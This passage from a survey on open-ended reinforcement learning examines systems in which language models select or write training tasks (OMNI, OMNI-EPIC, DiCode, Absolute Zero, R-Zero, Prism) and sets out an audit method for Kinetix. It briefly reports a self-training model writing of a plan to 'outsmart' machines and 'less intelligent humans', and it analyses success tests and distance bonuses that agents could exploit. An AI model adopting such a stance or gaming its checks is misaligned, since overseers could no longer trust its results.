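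GPT-3 and the agent were different observers in Hughes and colleagues' sense, and training improved when GPT-3's answers reflected what was new to the agent. Most people would probably have agreed with GPT-3's first answer. Even *OMNI* is inconsistent about synonyms, because it introduces them as another type of boring task but its oracle counts synonyms of the original 15 as interesting. So human judgements of what is interesting don't always help an agent learn. In preliminary tests, GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed their answers after seeing that the agent's success rates differed between synonyms, so a system might be able to make some of these corrections without a researcher.

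### A kitchen without a fixed task list

In the AI2-THOR experiment, set in a realistic three-dimensional kitchen, GPT-4 proposed tasks instead of filtering a list. Zhang and colleagues gave it the tasks that the agent could and couldn't do, and it proposed three more, along with code to check whether the agent had completed them. (A successor, OMNI-EPIC, has the model write the environments too.) After a million steps, OMNI's agents had learned 13 tasks, this time with a success rate above 60%. Agents that trained on randomly generated tasks learned two when the tasks were chosen by learning progress and none when they were sampled uniformly.

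This gap may have had little to do with how interesting the tasks were. The random tasks could require up to ten successive states of the kitchen, and most were too hard. Zhang and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, and one of its printed suggestions is just to find the coffee machine. They also tested each method only on tasks that had appeared in its training. A comparison with random tasks of one or two states would show how much of the gain came from easier tasks.

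### Human taste or removal of duplicates

Zhang and colleagues wrote the labels in Crafter and gave GPT-3 worked examples that taught it the rule behind them, so GPT-3's agreement with the labels is weak evidence that it has learned what people find interesting. The learning results are more convincing, because OMNI's agents also did better on the boring tasks, which OMNI almost never chose for training. Subtracting the medians suggests that they learned about 68 of the 90 boring tasks, compared with about 46 for agents guided by learning progress alone.

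A likely reason is that skills carry over. An agent that can find and mine iron once can often do it again, so practising many different tasks once each also prepares it for repeats. This shows that removing near-duplicates from training is useful, but not that doing so requires a sense of what people find interesting.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model's judgement with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each task description into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped the tasks, and the system treated tasks in the same group as duplicates. This method did as well as OMNI when the only boring tasks were repeats, but significantly worse when compound tasks were added, because a longer sentence about familiar actions can look newer than "collect coal".

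That second result shows that comparing the wording of tasks isn't enough, but a short program could also handle compound tasks. It would read the conditions that the game checks, ignore the numbers, and mark a task as redundant if the agent had already mastered every part. If this program matched OMNI, the language model would mainly save a researcher from writing it.

To test for taste, a researcher would need tasks that are all different and learnable but vary in how worthwhile they seem, such as making an iron pickaxe and standing on sand while facing north. People who don't know the purpose of the study would rate the tasks beforehand, and the language model would judge them without worked examples. One group of agents would train with the model's judgements and another with the same judgements shuffled among the tasks. Both groups would then attempt new tasks. If the first group did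 better, that would show that the content of the judgements matters, and comparing the judgements with the human ratings would show whether they resemble human taste.

### Estimating usefulness instead of interest

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) included a shuffled control in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, although they asked the language model a different question. They point out that learning progress on a task measures only the improvement on that task, whereas the full value of training also includes its immediate effect on other tasks and its effect on what the agent can learn later. They therefore asked the model to estimate, before training began, which tasks would help with which others.

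The estimates form a network in which the link from task s to task u has a strength C(s, u) between 0 and 1. The downstream value of practising task m is

D(m) = Σ w(t) × max [κ^length × product of the C values along the path]

where the sum runs over the unsolved tasks t that m can lead to, w(t) is the importance of t, the maximum picks the strongest path from m to t, and κ reduces the value of longer paths. Suppose one task leads to a second with strength 0.8, the second leads to the target with strength 0.9, and κ is 0.9. The first task's value for a target of importance 1 is 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.58. The curriculum then combines this value with measured learning progress. A second set of estimates indicates when the agent is ready to practise a task on which it has never succeeded.

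Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, another game of gathering and crafting. In one experiment they cared about a single target at a time. Average success rates after about 1.5 billion steps were:

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have at least 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

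On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended with similar success, but the estimates made learning faster.

The agents reached 64 wood by first practising with smaller amounts, which would count as boring repeats under the labels in *OMNI*. Whether a repeat is worth practising therefore depends on what the designer wants the agent to achieve, and a general judgement of how interesting a task is doesn't include that goal.

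In the control, Pappalardo and colleagues shuffled the task names in the network of estimates, and some of the benefit remained. In the successful runs for the dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled network still gave a high value to a useful earlier step by chance. The results also varied considerably across the five runs of each method, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

When all 256 goals mattered equally, the language model's estimates sped up early learning but made little difference by the end. They helped more when the agent could transfer skills between tasks by calling on behaviour learned for other goals as a subroutine. That agent reached 31.3% average success, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone.

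### How far models and people agree

Studies that collect ratings from people give more direct evidence about taste. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate 18 competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty. Twelve language models rated the same problems. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, while one half of the participants accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings. The best models therefore predicted average opinion about as well as other people did, although the set of problems was small and included 28 + 13, which people and models could easily agree was dull.

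The models did less well in other respects:

- Individual people disagreed more than repeated answers from a single model did. On a measure of distance between sets of ratings, two halves of the human group were 9.5 apart, while the models were between 12.4 and 21.9 from the human ratings. Some combinations of several models came as close as 9.1.
- For the average person, difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest. For the reasoning models it accounted for 90% or more.
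- In a survey of 48 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, people varied widely in how important they considered features such as a simple and elegant statement. Most models gave only one or two different answers about each feature across 50 attempts.

The link between interest and difficulty matters most for a system like OMNI, because learning progress already steers the agent away from tasks that are too easy or too hard. If a model's ratings of interest largely repeat its ratings of difficulty, they add little information beyond what learning progress provides.

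Agreement also varies with the subject. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared people's and models' judgements of how much fun 121 games would be. Models that answered without first reasoning in text matched people poorly, and more advanced models weren't consistently better. People sometimes split into two groups over the same game. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) found partial agreement between people and GPT-4o on how interesting images are, though GPT-4o still predicted visual interest better than earlier methods.

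Choosing research projects is closer to OMNI's larger goal, since a researcher has to decide what is worth learning next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people published in those areas in 2026. On a scale where 100% is the similarity among the human papers, the models' proposals scored about 26% for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Larger sets of proposals didn't close the gap.

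A proposal that resembles no human paper could still be a good idea that people have missed, so Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 192 human papers and model proposals without knowing which were which. The human papers averaged 71 out of 100 for expected success, and the models' proposals averaged 50. The gap was widest for proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that most of them weren't missed opportunities. But similarity to human work isn't the same as quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings.

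Further training may improve such judgements. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citation data to judge which research ideas will have more impact. Its judgements generalised to later years and unfamiliar fields. Because citations define good taste here, the model may also learn whatever fashions influence them. Zhang and colleagues proposed updating OMNI's language model with human feedback. They expect any model of interestingness to develop flaws once another system learns to produce tasks that it rates highly. Their experiments in Crafter and BabyAI couldn't reveal such flaws, because OMNI's language model only sorted tasks from lists that people had written.

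Mishra and colleagues provide early evidence on what happens when models also write the problems. After the researchers removed invalid problems by hand, people found many of the model-written mathematics problems engaging, with average ratings of about 60 out of 100. But the models were poor at predicting which of these problems people would prefer. Even the best model's judgments accounted for only 11% of the variation in people's ratings. That result could be due to chance, although the reported statistics imply that the comparison covered only about 24 problems.

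## Letting a language model write the tasks and environments

OMNI-EPIC, the successor to OMNI, has a language model write each new task as a program that builds the simulated world and calculates the reward. The level space therefore contains every program that the model could write and the simulator could run, rather than a set of values for chosen features such as POET's gap widths. Each program is a small generator, because it can place objects differently in every attempt.

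Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) presented the system in *OMNI-EPIC* and tested it with a simulated robot that learns tasks such as crossing bridges and kicking balls.

### How OMNI-EPIC adds a task

The system keeps an archive of the tasks that its agents have learned or failed to learn, each stored as a description and a program. One round works as follows:

1. The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the five learned tasks and five failed tasks most similar to it.
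2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, reads these tasks and describes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. The same model writes the environment in Python, including the objects, their movements, the reward, the end of an attempt and a test of success. If the program crashes, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. A second model, GPT-4o, compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. The task can qualify by being new, surprising, fun to watch, useful to humans or suitably challenging.
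5. The robot trains on the task for 2 million steps, starting from the agent that learned the most similar earlier task.
6. The success test from step 3 decides whether the robot has learned the task. After a failure, the model can revise the environment once before the task enters the archive as failed.

The check in step 4 is needed because the model that proposes a task receives only a small part of the archive and could repeat a task from the rest. Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks so that the model can build on them. In one run, the model combined two archived tasks, a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and the robot learned to cross the new bridge.

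The reward and the success test are separate functions. For a task such as running forward, the reward might depend on speed, while the success test checks whether the robot has passed a certain point. Training uses only the reward, so the robot has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in the success test. But both functions can still fail to measure the intended behavior.

In one printed program, the robot must start a chain reaction in a row of ten dominoes. The success test passes as soon as any domino moves downwards faster than 0.1 metres per second, so knocking over only the last domino would count. The reward increases by 10 points whenever one more domino is moving downwards and decreases by 10 whenever one fewer is. A domino that falls and comes to rest therefore adds nothing to the total reward, before discounting.

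Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge videos of the robot's attempts, and their judgments matched the success tests' results 72.7% of the time. Mistakes in these tests also affect later tasks, because the model uses the archive to estimate what the robot can do.

### What people still supply

| Part | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Seed tasks | Crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, kicking a ball into a goal |
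| Example programs | Complete environments, including a boat that starts at the press of a button and a door with a lever |
| Simulator | PyBullet, an existing physics simulator |
| Robot | An R2D2 robot that can wait, move forward or back, turn either way and jump |
| Prompts | The meaning of "interesting", the range of reward values and a list of banned tasks |
| Pretrained models | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and the model that measures similarity |
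| Training | The learning algorithm and the number of steps |

The prompts prohibit tasks that require the robot to navigate a maze or to grab, carry or stack objects. A reader who saw only the finished tasks might attribute the lack of mazes to the model instead of the prompts.

The example programs in the prompt for proposing tasks weaken one of the claims about novelty. Faldor and colleagues point out that the system produced moving platforms, buttons and levers even though the seed tasks contain no moving objects. But the printed examples already contain a moving boat, a button and a lever.

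### What the experiments measured

In the longest experiment, Faldor and colleagues ran the system for 200 rounds without training a robot, assuming instead that the robot could learn every task. Starting from the three seed tasks, the system generated tasks that included playing football against moving obstacles, making deliveries by conveyor belt, waiting tables and clearing a construction site.

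Several of these tasks require the robot to pick things up, which it can't do according to the prompt. If training had been run, the robot would probably have failed these tasks, and the model would have seen the failures in later rounds.

The programs can also be much simpler than their descriptions. The construction site is described as having an excavator that swings its arm, but the excavator in the code is a sphere moving in a circle. The bins are solid boxes. A piece of debris counts as picked up when the robot touches it, and then as placed when the debris touches the right box. The robot can therefore complete the clean-up by pushing 15 blocks against three boxes and returning to its starting point.

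Faldor and colleagues measured variety by turning each task's description and code into a list of numbers, reducing the lists to two dimensions and counting how many cells of a 50-by-50 grid contained a task. OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more cells than a version without the archive or a version without the judgements of interest. But because the measure includes the description, an excavator mentioned there can add to the measured variety even if the robot encounters only a sphere.

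Five shorter runs included training. In the one that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the check for interest rejected one. Two of the printed environments from this run are nearly identical. In both, the robot must push a two-metre cube into a circular target on a 50-metre square, and they differ mainly in whether the robot's starting position is fixed or random. The second may be a revision of the first, but either way it adds little variety.

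Enhanced POET measured progress by counting the environments of suitable difficulty that the system eventually solved. Faldor and colleagues added the requirement that a language model rate the task as interesting. For OMNI-EPIC this made no difference, because the model rated every learned task as interesting. That is weak evidence that the tasks were interesting, since another model had already filtered them with a similar question.

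Further runs changed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Example tasks drawn at random from the archive | 5 |
| No failed tasks in the prompt | 7 |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 |

The last result is somewhat unclear because the prompt for that version also asked for "rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which would make tasks harder in any case. A comparison with five repeats provides better evidence. Agents that started from earlier agents learned a median of 63.2% of their tasks, while agents that started from scratch with the same number of steps learned 36.8%.

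### A generator for any environment

In *AI-GAs*, Clune calls a way of representing environments "Darwin Complete" if it can express any possible learning environment. The name follows "Turing complete", the term for a system that can carry out any computation. POET falls far short because its five features can't describe a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess.

Code meets the standard of Darwin Completeness in principle, at least for environments a computer can simulate, because Python is Turing complete. Faldor and colleagues restricted the model to one simulator, and they state that OMNI-EPIC is not yet Darwin Complete. They suggest letting a model install other simulators, modify them or write new ones.

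Even that would settle only what the level space contains. Which environments appear also depends on the base distribution, which here is the probability that the model writes each program in response to its prompt. The model may almost never write a program that is possible, just as a generator that places walls at random could produce a labyrinth but almost never does.

Clune also warned that a fully expressive generator might have too many possibilities to search. In an early experiment, a neural network learned to generate training images for a second network learning to recognise handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, but the second network learned four times faster from them than from real digits. A generator trained only to help another model learn therefore doesn't have to produce anything meaningful to people.

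Clune suggested restricting environments to a simulator with our laws of physics, partly so that the skills would be relevant to our world. A language model instead narrows the search towards the kinds of task people describe, because it was trained on human writing. This partly explains why OMNI-EPIC finds usable tasks so quickly, but it also makes the base distribution depend on human culture. Faldor and colleagues searched online and didn't find the same environments, but they can't rule out that the model reproduces some from its training data. They expect that a growing archive could lead the model beyond human examples, but 200 rounds are too few to test this.

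### Writing levels for one difficult game

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* presents DiCode, which has the narrower aim of training a single agent to play Craftax, the crafting game from the previous section. Qwen3-235B, a language model with publicly available weights, writes code for easier or more focused versions of the game, and the agent practices on them.

DiCode starts from four hand-written environments, about collecting coal, fighting a zombie, making a pickaxe and surviving. To create a new one, it first looks for parent environments that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing offspring, if any, the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. It then picks one of these parents with probability proportional to its learnability, which favours those the agent solves about half the time.

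The language model receives the parent environment's description and the agent's success rates in that environment and in the full game. It describes a new environment and then writes the code for it. About 60% of the programs run, and DiCode discards the others. The agent always spends 20% of its training on the full game and splits the rest between new environments and old ones. DiCode also selects the old ones mainly by learnability.

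DiCode's designers added a bonus for reaching an environment's goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the full game. Craftax already gives points for simple things such as eating and collecting materials, so without the bonus an agent could gather those points and ignore the goal. The low success rate would then mislead the language model into treating the goal as too hard.

After 2 billion steps, the results in the full game were:

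| | Best other method | DiCode |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 41.59 | 48.55 |
| Makes iron armour | 15% | 47% |
| Enters the Gnomish Mines | 9% | 32% |
| Defeats a gnome warrior | 0% | 15% |
| Defeats a gnome archer | 0% | 11% |

Most of the gain depended on letting the language model change the game's starting conditions and mechanics. When it could choose only the goal, the average return was 42.82. When it had no information about the parent or the agent's performance, the average return was 41.12, about the same as with no curriculum.

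Choosing parents at random lowered the average return only to 46.44, but success against the gnomes fell below 1%. Learnability therefore mattered most for the hardest skills. Using a smaller language model also lowered the return, to 45.88 with 80 billion parameters and 44.38 with 30 billion.

The comparison with other methods is less direct. Those methods could choose only among random seeds, which change the terrain but can't start the agent with a sword or make monsters weaker. DiCode therefore had a much more useful set of levels to search, as well as a different way of searching. A hand-written generator that varied the agent's equipment and the monsters' strength would help separate the two effects. DiCode also took about 32 hours to train, compared with 9 for the agent without a curriculum, because the computer had to compile new code throughout.

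The paper describes the language model as spontaneously developing "teacher-like" strategies, such as removing help once the agent no longer needs it. But the prompt calls the model an expert curriculum designer, tells it to add a small new challenge to each parent, and recommends using the starting conditions to skip skills the agent has mastered. Comments in two of the hand-written environments also label the extra help as "scaffolding". The model applied these ideas to particular cases, but people supplied much of the teaching method.

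People also wrote the interface between the model and the game, Craftax. Through it, the model can adjust 12 numbers that control the game's mechanics, such as how much damage monsters do, but it can't add new mechanics. Every goal is a combination of existing achievements.

### Worlds without a simulator

A learned world generator, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also replaces the simulator with a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action. Faldor and colleagues discuss an earlier version of Genie, from 2024, as a way to generate game environments, but note that this work didn't train agents in them or adjust the difficulty to an agent's progress.

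With such a generator, nobody has to write the rules of the world, but a builder also has no readable code to check for flaws such as a coin that is always on the right or a reward that cancels itself out. DiCode keeps a conventional game engine partly because learned models can hallucinate events that break the rules. The training data also becomes a design choice, because it influences which worlds the network can produce convincingly.

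### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can also write problems for itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Absolute Zero*, where one model both proposes programming puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. This can become three kinds of problem:

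- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that works.
- In induction, it sees a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

A Python interpreter runs each proposed program and supplies the correct output, so nobody has to write an answer key. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

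The model earns a reward for proposing a problem as well as for solving one. If r is the share of its attempts at the problem that succeed, the reward for proposing it is 1 − r, or zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A problem solved once in ten attempts therefore earns 0.9, while one solved five times in ten earns 0.5, although the second scores higher on learnability. Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the model can occasionally solve.

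This stage of training uses no human-written problems. It starts with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues write that the model could start without it. The training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small model specialised in programming, from 40.2 to 50.4 on programming and mathematics tests. The best earlier model of that size in their comparison had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems and scored 48.6.

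That earlier model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 46.8 when Zhao and colleagues trained it on its own problems. The human-selected problems therefore still gave the better result from the same starting model, and the record depended partly on starting from a model already trained on more code.

Other results also show how much the starting model contributes. A programming model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, one with 7 billion gained 10.2, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general model only to solve problems and not to propose them, it still scored 45.4, keeping four-fifths of its improvement. It had apparently already learned to write useful puzzles during pretraining.

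The three kinds of problem, which people chose, mattered more than training the proposer. With deduction problems alone, the score was 43.3. Showing the model its earlier puzzles and asking for something different also mattered, and the score fell to 43.8 without it.

Dependence on pretraining limits any safety benefit from avoiding human data. Kumar and Garrabrant had hoped that agents trained in generated worlds would learn little about people. These puzzles need not mention people, but a pretrained language model has already learned a lot about them. During training, a version based on Llama 3.1 wrote of a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called for continued oversight.

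### Problems that only look different

Systems that set their own problems tend to become repetitive. Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined this in *R-Diverse*, using a system called R-Zero, in which one copy of a language model writes mathematics problems in ordinary language and another solves them. No interpreter checks the answers, so R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. If s is the share of attempts that give this answer, the problem's score is min(s, 1 − s), which is highest when half the attempts give it. A badly worded question could also split the answers this way.

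R-Zero penalises problems that resemble others in the same batch, but it compares only their wording. The model can therefore avoid the penalty by writing one problem about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels, even if both need the same calculation. It can also repeat problems from earlier rounds. Li and colleagues found that the penalty kept falling during training, which suggested that the problems were becoming more varied, but repetition increased both within and between rounds. R-Zero usually stopped improving or got worse after three rounds.

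Their remedy translates every problem into a short program with neutral variable names, so that the two stories above produce almost the same code. The system then penalises similarity to all earlier problems as well as those in the current batch. It also mixes old problems into each round so that the solver doesn't forget them. On seven mathematics tests, the average scores for a model with 4 billion parameters were:

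| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.58 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.42 |
| R-Zero | 49.07 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.68 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.59 |

The three-round result is the fairer comparison with R-Zero, and R-Diverse leads by only 1.61 points there. The main benefit of R-Diverse is that it kept improving after R-Zero stopped.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports a loss of variety that standard measures miss. It suggests that this happens because questions in ordinary language have no check comparable to the rules of Go, which determine which moves are legal and who has won. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) adds that models tend to propose neat, familiar tasks that match their pretraining data, rather than ones involving, for example, subtle metaphors or rare logical paradoxes. The problem is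 worse where nobody can verify the answers, because the system then also lacks a reliable measure of difficulty.

One way to restore variety is to give the model a map of what it has missed. Mishra (2026) does this in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* with a system called Prism. It sorts about 12,500 human-written competition problems from MATH into 128 groups by meaning. It assigns each new problem to the nearest group and rewards the model more for groups it has rarely visited:

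reward = g(p) × (1 + 5 × exp(−n / n̄))

Here n is a running count of the problems in that group and n̄ is the average count over all groups. The factor g(p) is highest when the solver's success rate p is 75%, and it is zero when p is below 50% or above 90%. At equal difficulty, a problem from an unvisited group has its reward multiplied by 6, and one from a group visited three times as often as average has its reward multiplied by about 1.25.

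Prism achieved the highest accuracy on six of seven mathematics tests, beating R-Zero by 3.98 points on one of them. But Mishra acknowledges that it isn't strictly free of external data, because the groups come from the MATH dataset. If the model wrote a problem from a branch of mathematics that competitions ignore, Prism would still assign it to the nearest competition topic. The problem would earn that topic's bonus, with no extra reward for being new.

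## How to audit a generated environment for human choices

Mishra disclosed that Prism's topic groups came from human-written problems, but few papers list all their human inputs in one place. Some inputs are in an appendix or a configuration file, and others are constants that nobody thought of as decisions, such as the position of CoinRun's coin. A reader with access to the paper and the code can find most of these inputs and test which ones matter.

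### The procedure

1. List everything that people fixed, under the six decisions: what may vary, how the generator draws levels, what earns reward, which levels enter training, what counts as new, and how the tests work.
2. Write down each value and the reason its designers gave, even if the entry is "none given".
3. Mark the values that an algorithm changes during training, and record what that algorithm maximises and who chose the objective.
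4. Change one choice at a time, retrain and compare.
5. Test the agent on levels that the generator can't produce.

Auditors can miss fixed elements when reading the code, so it helps to generate a thousand levels and record the range of every property. An agent may come to rely on a property that never changes. It also helps to check for properties that always change together, such as the gap sizes and bombs in Ninja.

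Designers often give little justification for their choices. Procgen's designers, for example, called its training budget arbitrary, so a reader at least knows that another number would have been as good.

### An audit sheet for Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) builds a two-dimensional physics world from four kinds of part: circles, convex polygons, joints that connect shapes, and thrusters that push them. Some joints have motors. The agent controls every motor and thruster on a level, so it may drive a car on one level and work a catapult on the next. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue shape without touching a red one.

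Levels come in three sizes, with these limits:

| Size | Polygons | Circles | Joints | Thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The polygon limits appear to include the floor, ceiling and two side walls that every level has. If so, a small level can contain only three other shapes, including the green and blue ones.

The first three steps of the audit produce this sheet:

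| Decision | Value in Kinetix | Reason given | Changed by an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may vary | Shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, within the size limits | Few parts can represent many tasks | No |
| Base distribution | Random additions to an empty level, with one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster | Fewer useless levels | No |
| Reward | +1 for touching blue, −1 for touching red, plus a bonus for getting closer | Simple and expressive; the bonus helps learning | No |
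| Admission | A filter for trivial levels, then selection by learnability | Removes levels that are too easy or impossible | Yes, the selected levels change |
| What counts as new | No measure | None given | No |
| Testing | 74 hand-designed levels | They test motor control, navigation, planning and physical reasoning | No |

Published values also need checking against the code. An unofficial copy, tree3po's *kinet-test*, matches the paper's limits for small levels. But according to the official repository, FLAIROx's *Kinetix*, the left wall was 5 centimetres out of place in every experiment in the paper, on levels 5 metres wide. Anyone reproducing the results should use version 0.1.0 of the code.

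### How Kinetix draws, rewards and selects levels

The generator adds shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to an existing shape, and tries to avoid overlaps. The probabilities of these random choices determine how often a level contains anything like a vehicle, but Matthews and colleagues don't report them. An auditor can look for them in the generator's code or estimate their effect by sampling levels. In 10,000 samples, a kind of level with a true share of 1% will appear about 100 times, give or take 20. A kind that never appears probably has a share below 0.03%.

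The bonus for getting closer is κ(d_t − d_{t+1}), where d is the distance between the green and blue shapes and κ is a weight. Matthews and colleagues tuned κ so that the bonus wouldn't dominate. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same generator and sets κ to 0.2. If distances are in metres, an agent that moves the green shape from 3 metres to half a metre from the blue one and stops there earns 0.5 before discounting, which is half the reward for success. It can earn this even on a level where touching the blue shape is impossible.

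In the 2026 study, the filter rejects levels that are solved within 64 steps while the agent does nothing. Attempts last up to 256 steps, so a level where a ball rolls into place on its own at step 100 passes.

Matthews and colleagues then use SFL, which selects levels by learnability. For each selection, SFL draws 12,288 random levels, runs the agent for 512 steps on each and keeps the 1,024 highest-scoring levels, or one in 12. Half of the training levels come from this set and the other half are random. If attempts last up to 256 steps here too, the agent gets only two attempts at a level where it keeps running out of time. An agent with a 10% chance of success would fail both 81% of the time, and SFL would then score the level the same as an impossible one.

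Rutherford and colleagues chose SFL's learnability objective, p(1 − p), and Matthews and colleagues adopted it after preliminary runs with other methods. Michael Beukman and Jakob Foerster worked on both papers. The objective doesn't reward variety, so if a thousand near-copies of one level scored highest, SFL would select them all.

### What transferred to the hand-designed levels

Some of the 74 test levels imitate standard tasks such as Lunar Lander and simulated walking robots. Matthews and colleagues made others, including a pinball table and a lorry, specifically for Kinetix. They trained agents on random levels for 5 billion steps at each size, then tested them on the test levels without further training. The agents solved most of the small test levels and some of the medium ones, and improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. Performance on a few test levels fell during training,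 which Matthews and colleagues suggest may indicate a bias in the training levels.

Training on random levels also helped agents learn particular tasks later. In Car-Ramp, a car has to move away from the goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. An agent already trained on random large levels solved it about 5% of the time at first, and reliably after a little practice. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only two of the 74 levels.

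The distance bonus may explain part of the Car-Ramp result, because it penalises moving away from the goal. Repeating the direct training with κ set to 0 would show how much the bonus matters.

Another test put the blue shape out of reach at the top of the level, at a random horizontal position, and measured whether the agent moved its machine underneath. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven machine, less well with a snake, and even less well with 2,000 randomly generated machines. This is good evidence that the agent can steer unfamiliar machines. But it doesn't show whether the agent has learned to touch the blue shape or only to get close to it, because an agent with either goal would move underneath the shape.

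### Which single-choice experiments exist

Matthews and colleagues changed several choices separately:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random levels instead of SFL | Worse at every size |
| PLR or ACCEL instead of SFL | No significant gain over random levels |
| No filter for trivial levels, with SFL | No large difference |
| One long list of numbers as input instead of separate shapes and joints | Significantly worse |
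| Continuous motor power instead of off or full power | Worse |
| Images as input instead of separate shapes and joints | Slightly worse |

On large levels, an agent trained on random levels did worse than one that acted at random. Matthews and colleagues suspect that more random levels are unsolvable at this size, which would leave the agent less to learn from. Mead and colleagues point out that research on environment design has mostly used small environments, where random generation can produce useful levels. A result from small mazes may therefore not hold for a generator like this one.

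The filter probably made little difference because SFL already gives a score of zero to levels the agent always solves. It might matter more for an agent that trains on random levels, but Matthews and colleagues don't report that run. Changing one choice at a time can make a choice look unimportant when another has the same effect, so an auditor should also try removing both together.

PLR may have done poorly because it used MaxMC, the regret estimate that Rutherford and colleagues had found unreliable, rather than because it replays levels.

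For the last two rows of the table, Matthews and colleagues trained agents directly on the 74 test levels. They cite the results to support the settings in their main experiments, so the test set isn't entirely independent of the design.

They report no experiments that change the weight of the distance bonus, the generator's probabilities or the share of levels that SFL keeps, and they leave other rewards to future work. Testing a formula such as p(1 − p)², which peaks when the success rate p is one third, would show whether the preference for levels with a success rate of one half matters.

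A control with easier random levels is also missing. Gilewicz and colleagues included random controls with easy and with mixed terrain in their robot study. The equivalent in Kinetix would be to train on an unselected, random mixture of small and medium levels and test on medium ones. If this did as well as SFL, much of SFL's advantage would probably come from easier levels.

Some of these runs need only one changed setting. For example, setting the replay probability to 0 turns PLR into domain randomization, according to the page for FlairOx's *Kinetix* Python package. However, a billion steps on medium levels took about nine hours on one GPU, so testing each change with five runs of 5 billion steps would take about 225 hours. Shorter runs are risky because Matthews and colleagues found that general ability appeared only after billions of steps.

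The training algorithm can also hide the effect of a change to the generator. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) reports that agents trained with SFL on Kinetix kept improving for much longer when they practised on more levels in parallel. If agents stop improving for reasons unrelated to the levels, those trained on two different generators may get the same score.

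### Levels that the generator can't produce

All 74 test levels are within Kinetix's level space. The generator could produce the pinball table but almost certainly never will. The tests therefore measure how the agent handles very rare levels.

The size limits make it easy to test on levels that the training generator can't produce. For example, a machine with two joints is possible in medium levels but not in small ones. In a single run, training on small levels slightly improved performance on the medium test levels. *DiscoGen* also uses this size difference to test learning algorithms, developing them on small levels and evaluating them on medium and large ones.

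An auditor can also test the agent on a level that breaks one of the generator's rules. Every training level has exactly one blue shape, so a test level could have two, with the nearer one behind a barrier and the farther one reachable. If the agent pressed against the barrier, that would suggest it had learned to get closer to a blue shape rather than to touch one. The second shape might also have confused it, so the auditor should first check that the agent can handle two blue shapes when both are reachable.

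### Common errors in judging human input

Counting levels instead of kinds of task makes a generator look more varied than it is. Matthews and colleagues generated tens of millions of tasks for Kinetix. The project's website, *Investigating large-scale training of RL agents in a vast and diverse space*, contrasts its "semantically diverse tasks" with mazes that differ only in where the obstacles are. The contrast is fair, since driving a car and working a catapult require different skills, but the number of levels doesn't measure that difference.

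An auditor could roughly classify medium levels by the number of joints (0 to 2), the number of thrusters (0 to 2), whether there is a red shape, and whether the green shape is part of a machine the agent controls. That gives 36 combinations, or 32 without those that have neither a joint nor a thruster. The number depends on the auditor's categories, and these would put a car and a snake in the same group, but the classification would still show whether a few combinations make up most of the training data.

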